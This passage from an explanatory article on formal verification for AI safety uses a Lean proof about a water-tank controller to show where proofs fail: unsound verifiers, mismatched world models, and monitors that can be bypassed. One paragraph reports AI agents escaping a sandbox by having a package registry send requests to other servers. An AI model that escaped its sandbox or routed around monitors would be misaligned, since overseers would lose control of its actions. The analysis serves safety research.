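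Lean 4.35 includes both kernels, as well as nanoda and lean4lean. The command `lake check --paranoid` rechecks a project with all of them but does not compare the project's statements with a challenge file. De Moura acknowledges that external kernels cannot yet handle the largest Lean projects, one of which has over 50 million lines.

### When a safety proof protects anything

Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof makes a deployed system safe. The proof itself establishes none of them:

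1. The verifier is sound, so it accepts only genuine proofs.
2. The theory in which the proof takes place is consistent.
3. The mathematical definitions express what people mean by safety.
4. The *schema*, which links the symbols of the model to things in the world, fits the deployed system.

The bugs in Lean's kernel were failures of the verifier. Tests cannot prove a verifier sound, for the same reason they cannot prove a program safe.

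Kang and Kim show why consistency is enough for safety claims of the usual form, even though a consistent theory can prove false statements. Suppose Lean proved `tank_safe`, but some run of the model emptied the tank. That run is a finite computation, so Lean could also prove that it happens. Lean would then prove both a statement and its negation, which would make it inconsistent.

There are good reasons to think Lean's theory is consistent. Werner and Carneiro showed that it is consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent with an added axiom that there are infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, a kind of very large infinite number. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved that Lean's theory and this extended set theory agree on every statement of second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The tank's safety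 can be stated in this language, so anyone who accepts the extended set theory has no additional reason to doubt Lean's logic here.

The schema failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox. The tests treated the package registry as a channel for downloading software, but the agents could also make the deployed registry send requests to other servers. A valid proof about the tested model would not have prevented the escape.

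Kang and Kim conclude that a proof moves the risk instead of removing it. People can share and study a verifier, a theory and many definitions across thousands of proofs. But every deployed system needs its own schema, which an attacker will test.

### An audit of the tank

The water company can apply these conditions to `tank_safe` by asking six questions.

**Does `isBad` identify the right states?** Some simple examples help to answer this:

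```
example : isBad (0, true) = true := by decide
example : isBad (12, false) = true := by decide
example : isBad (6, false) = false := by decide
```

These tests are worthwhile even though the definition is short, because `==` in `isBad` uses whichever equality test Lean finds for numbers. If the file had declared an equality test that always returns false, no state would count as bad and the theorem would be trivial.

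The earlier tests for vacuous models check whether the model has the runs it should. They cover missing initial states, missing steps and clipping that hides an overflow.

The theorem covers only runs that start at level 6 with the pump off, so it applies to the real tank only if the tank starts in that state. If the controller restarts after a power cut with the tank at level 2 and the pump off, a demand of 2 empties the tank.

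The proof applies to the installed controller only if that controller matches the model, which uses a threshold of 5. If an operator changes the threshold to 6, the tank can overflow, even though the theorem about the old controller remains true.

**What keeps demand at or below 2?** Two steps with a demand of 3 would take the level from 6 to 3 and then to 0. The company needs a physical reason for the limit, such as the width of a pipe, because past readings cannot rule out a higher demand.

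The theorem does not cover the tank's level between the model's steps. The model can reach level 2 with the pump on, and a demand of 2 then leads to level 3. But in the real tank, consumers might draw their water before the pump delivers any, which would leave the tank empty in between. The controller would then be unsafe despite a valid proof.

The last four problems concern the relation between the model and the tank, so none of the four levels of checking would reveal them. The company has to inspect the pump, the pipes and the installed software.

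### The objection about world models

The main criticism of guaranteed safe AI is that the hard part is the world model and the specification, not the checking. The audit supports this. A computer can check the tank's invariant almost instantly, but someone who knows the plant has to find out how demand behaves. The problem is far greater for an AI system that writes software or advises people, because its effects depend on other programs and on human reactions that nobody can model precisely.

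Proponents reply that a model can be conservative, a specification can be narrow, and monitoring can detect when the model is wrong. The tank example shows what each can achieve.

A conservative model over-approximates the real system. If the company is unsure about demand, it can allow values from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 2. No threshold then keeps the tank safe, because two demands of 3 empty it if the threshold is 5 or less, and three steps without demand fill it if the threshold is 6 or more. To be safe for every demand up to 3, the company would need a larger tank, such as one that is full at 13 instead of 12, with the threshold set to 6. A conservative model must still put some limit on demand, because no controller is safe if demand can be arbitrarily large.

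A narrow specification avoids having to define harm. "The water level stays between 1 and 11" is easy to state and measure, but it leaves out most of what can go wrong. The theorem would still hold if the water were poisoned. A narrow specification is useful when a few measurable quantities account for most of the danger, and someone has to argue outside the logic that they do.

Runtime monitoring compares the system's behaviour with the model and switches to a safe fallback if they disagree. In the original tank, a monitor can calculate each demand from the change in level. From any reachable state, a single demand of 3 leaves at least one unit of water, and the tank stays safe if demand never exceeds 2 after that. A monitor that restricts the outflow after the first violation would therefore prevent the tank from running dry, and a checker could prove this.

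The same monitor fails if the level sensor sticks at 6. The controller then keeps the pump off while the real tank runs dry, but the monitor reads a constant level, which matches the model when nobody uses any water. Kang and Kim similarly point out that a sandbox monitor can block only what passes through it, so somebody has to show that there is no other route.

The proponents' reply therefore works for systems with a few measurable quantities, known limits on disturbances and a fallback that acts in time, but not yet for an AI system with broad access to people and computers. A model conservative enough to cover everything such an AI system might affect would allow so many possible outcomes that hardly any useful safety property could be proved.

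Designers can sometimes turn such a system into an easier case by limiting what it controls. For example, an AI could choose the pump setting to save electricity, with a small filter between the AI and the pump. The filter would pass on the AI's choice only if it would keep the tank inside its invariant under every possible demand. Otherwise the filter would apply the threshold rule, which always keeps the tank inside the invariant. The safety proof would then cover any AI, without anyone having to model how it works. But the proof would depend on the AI affecting the tank only through the filter, which the company would have to check on the real network.
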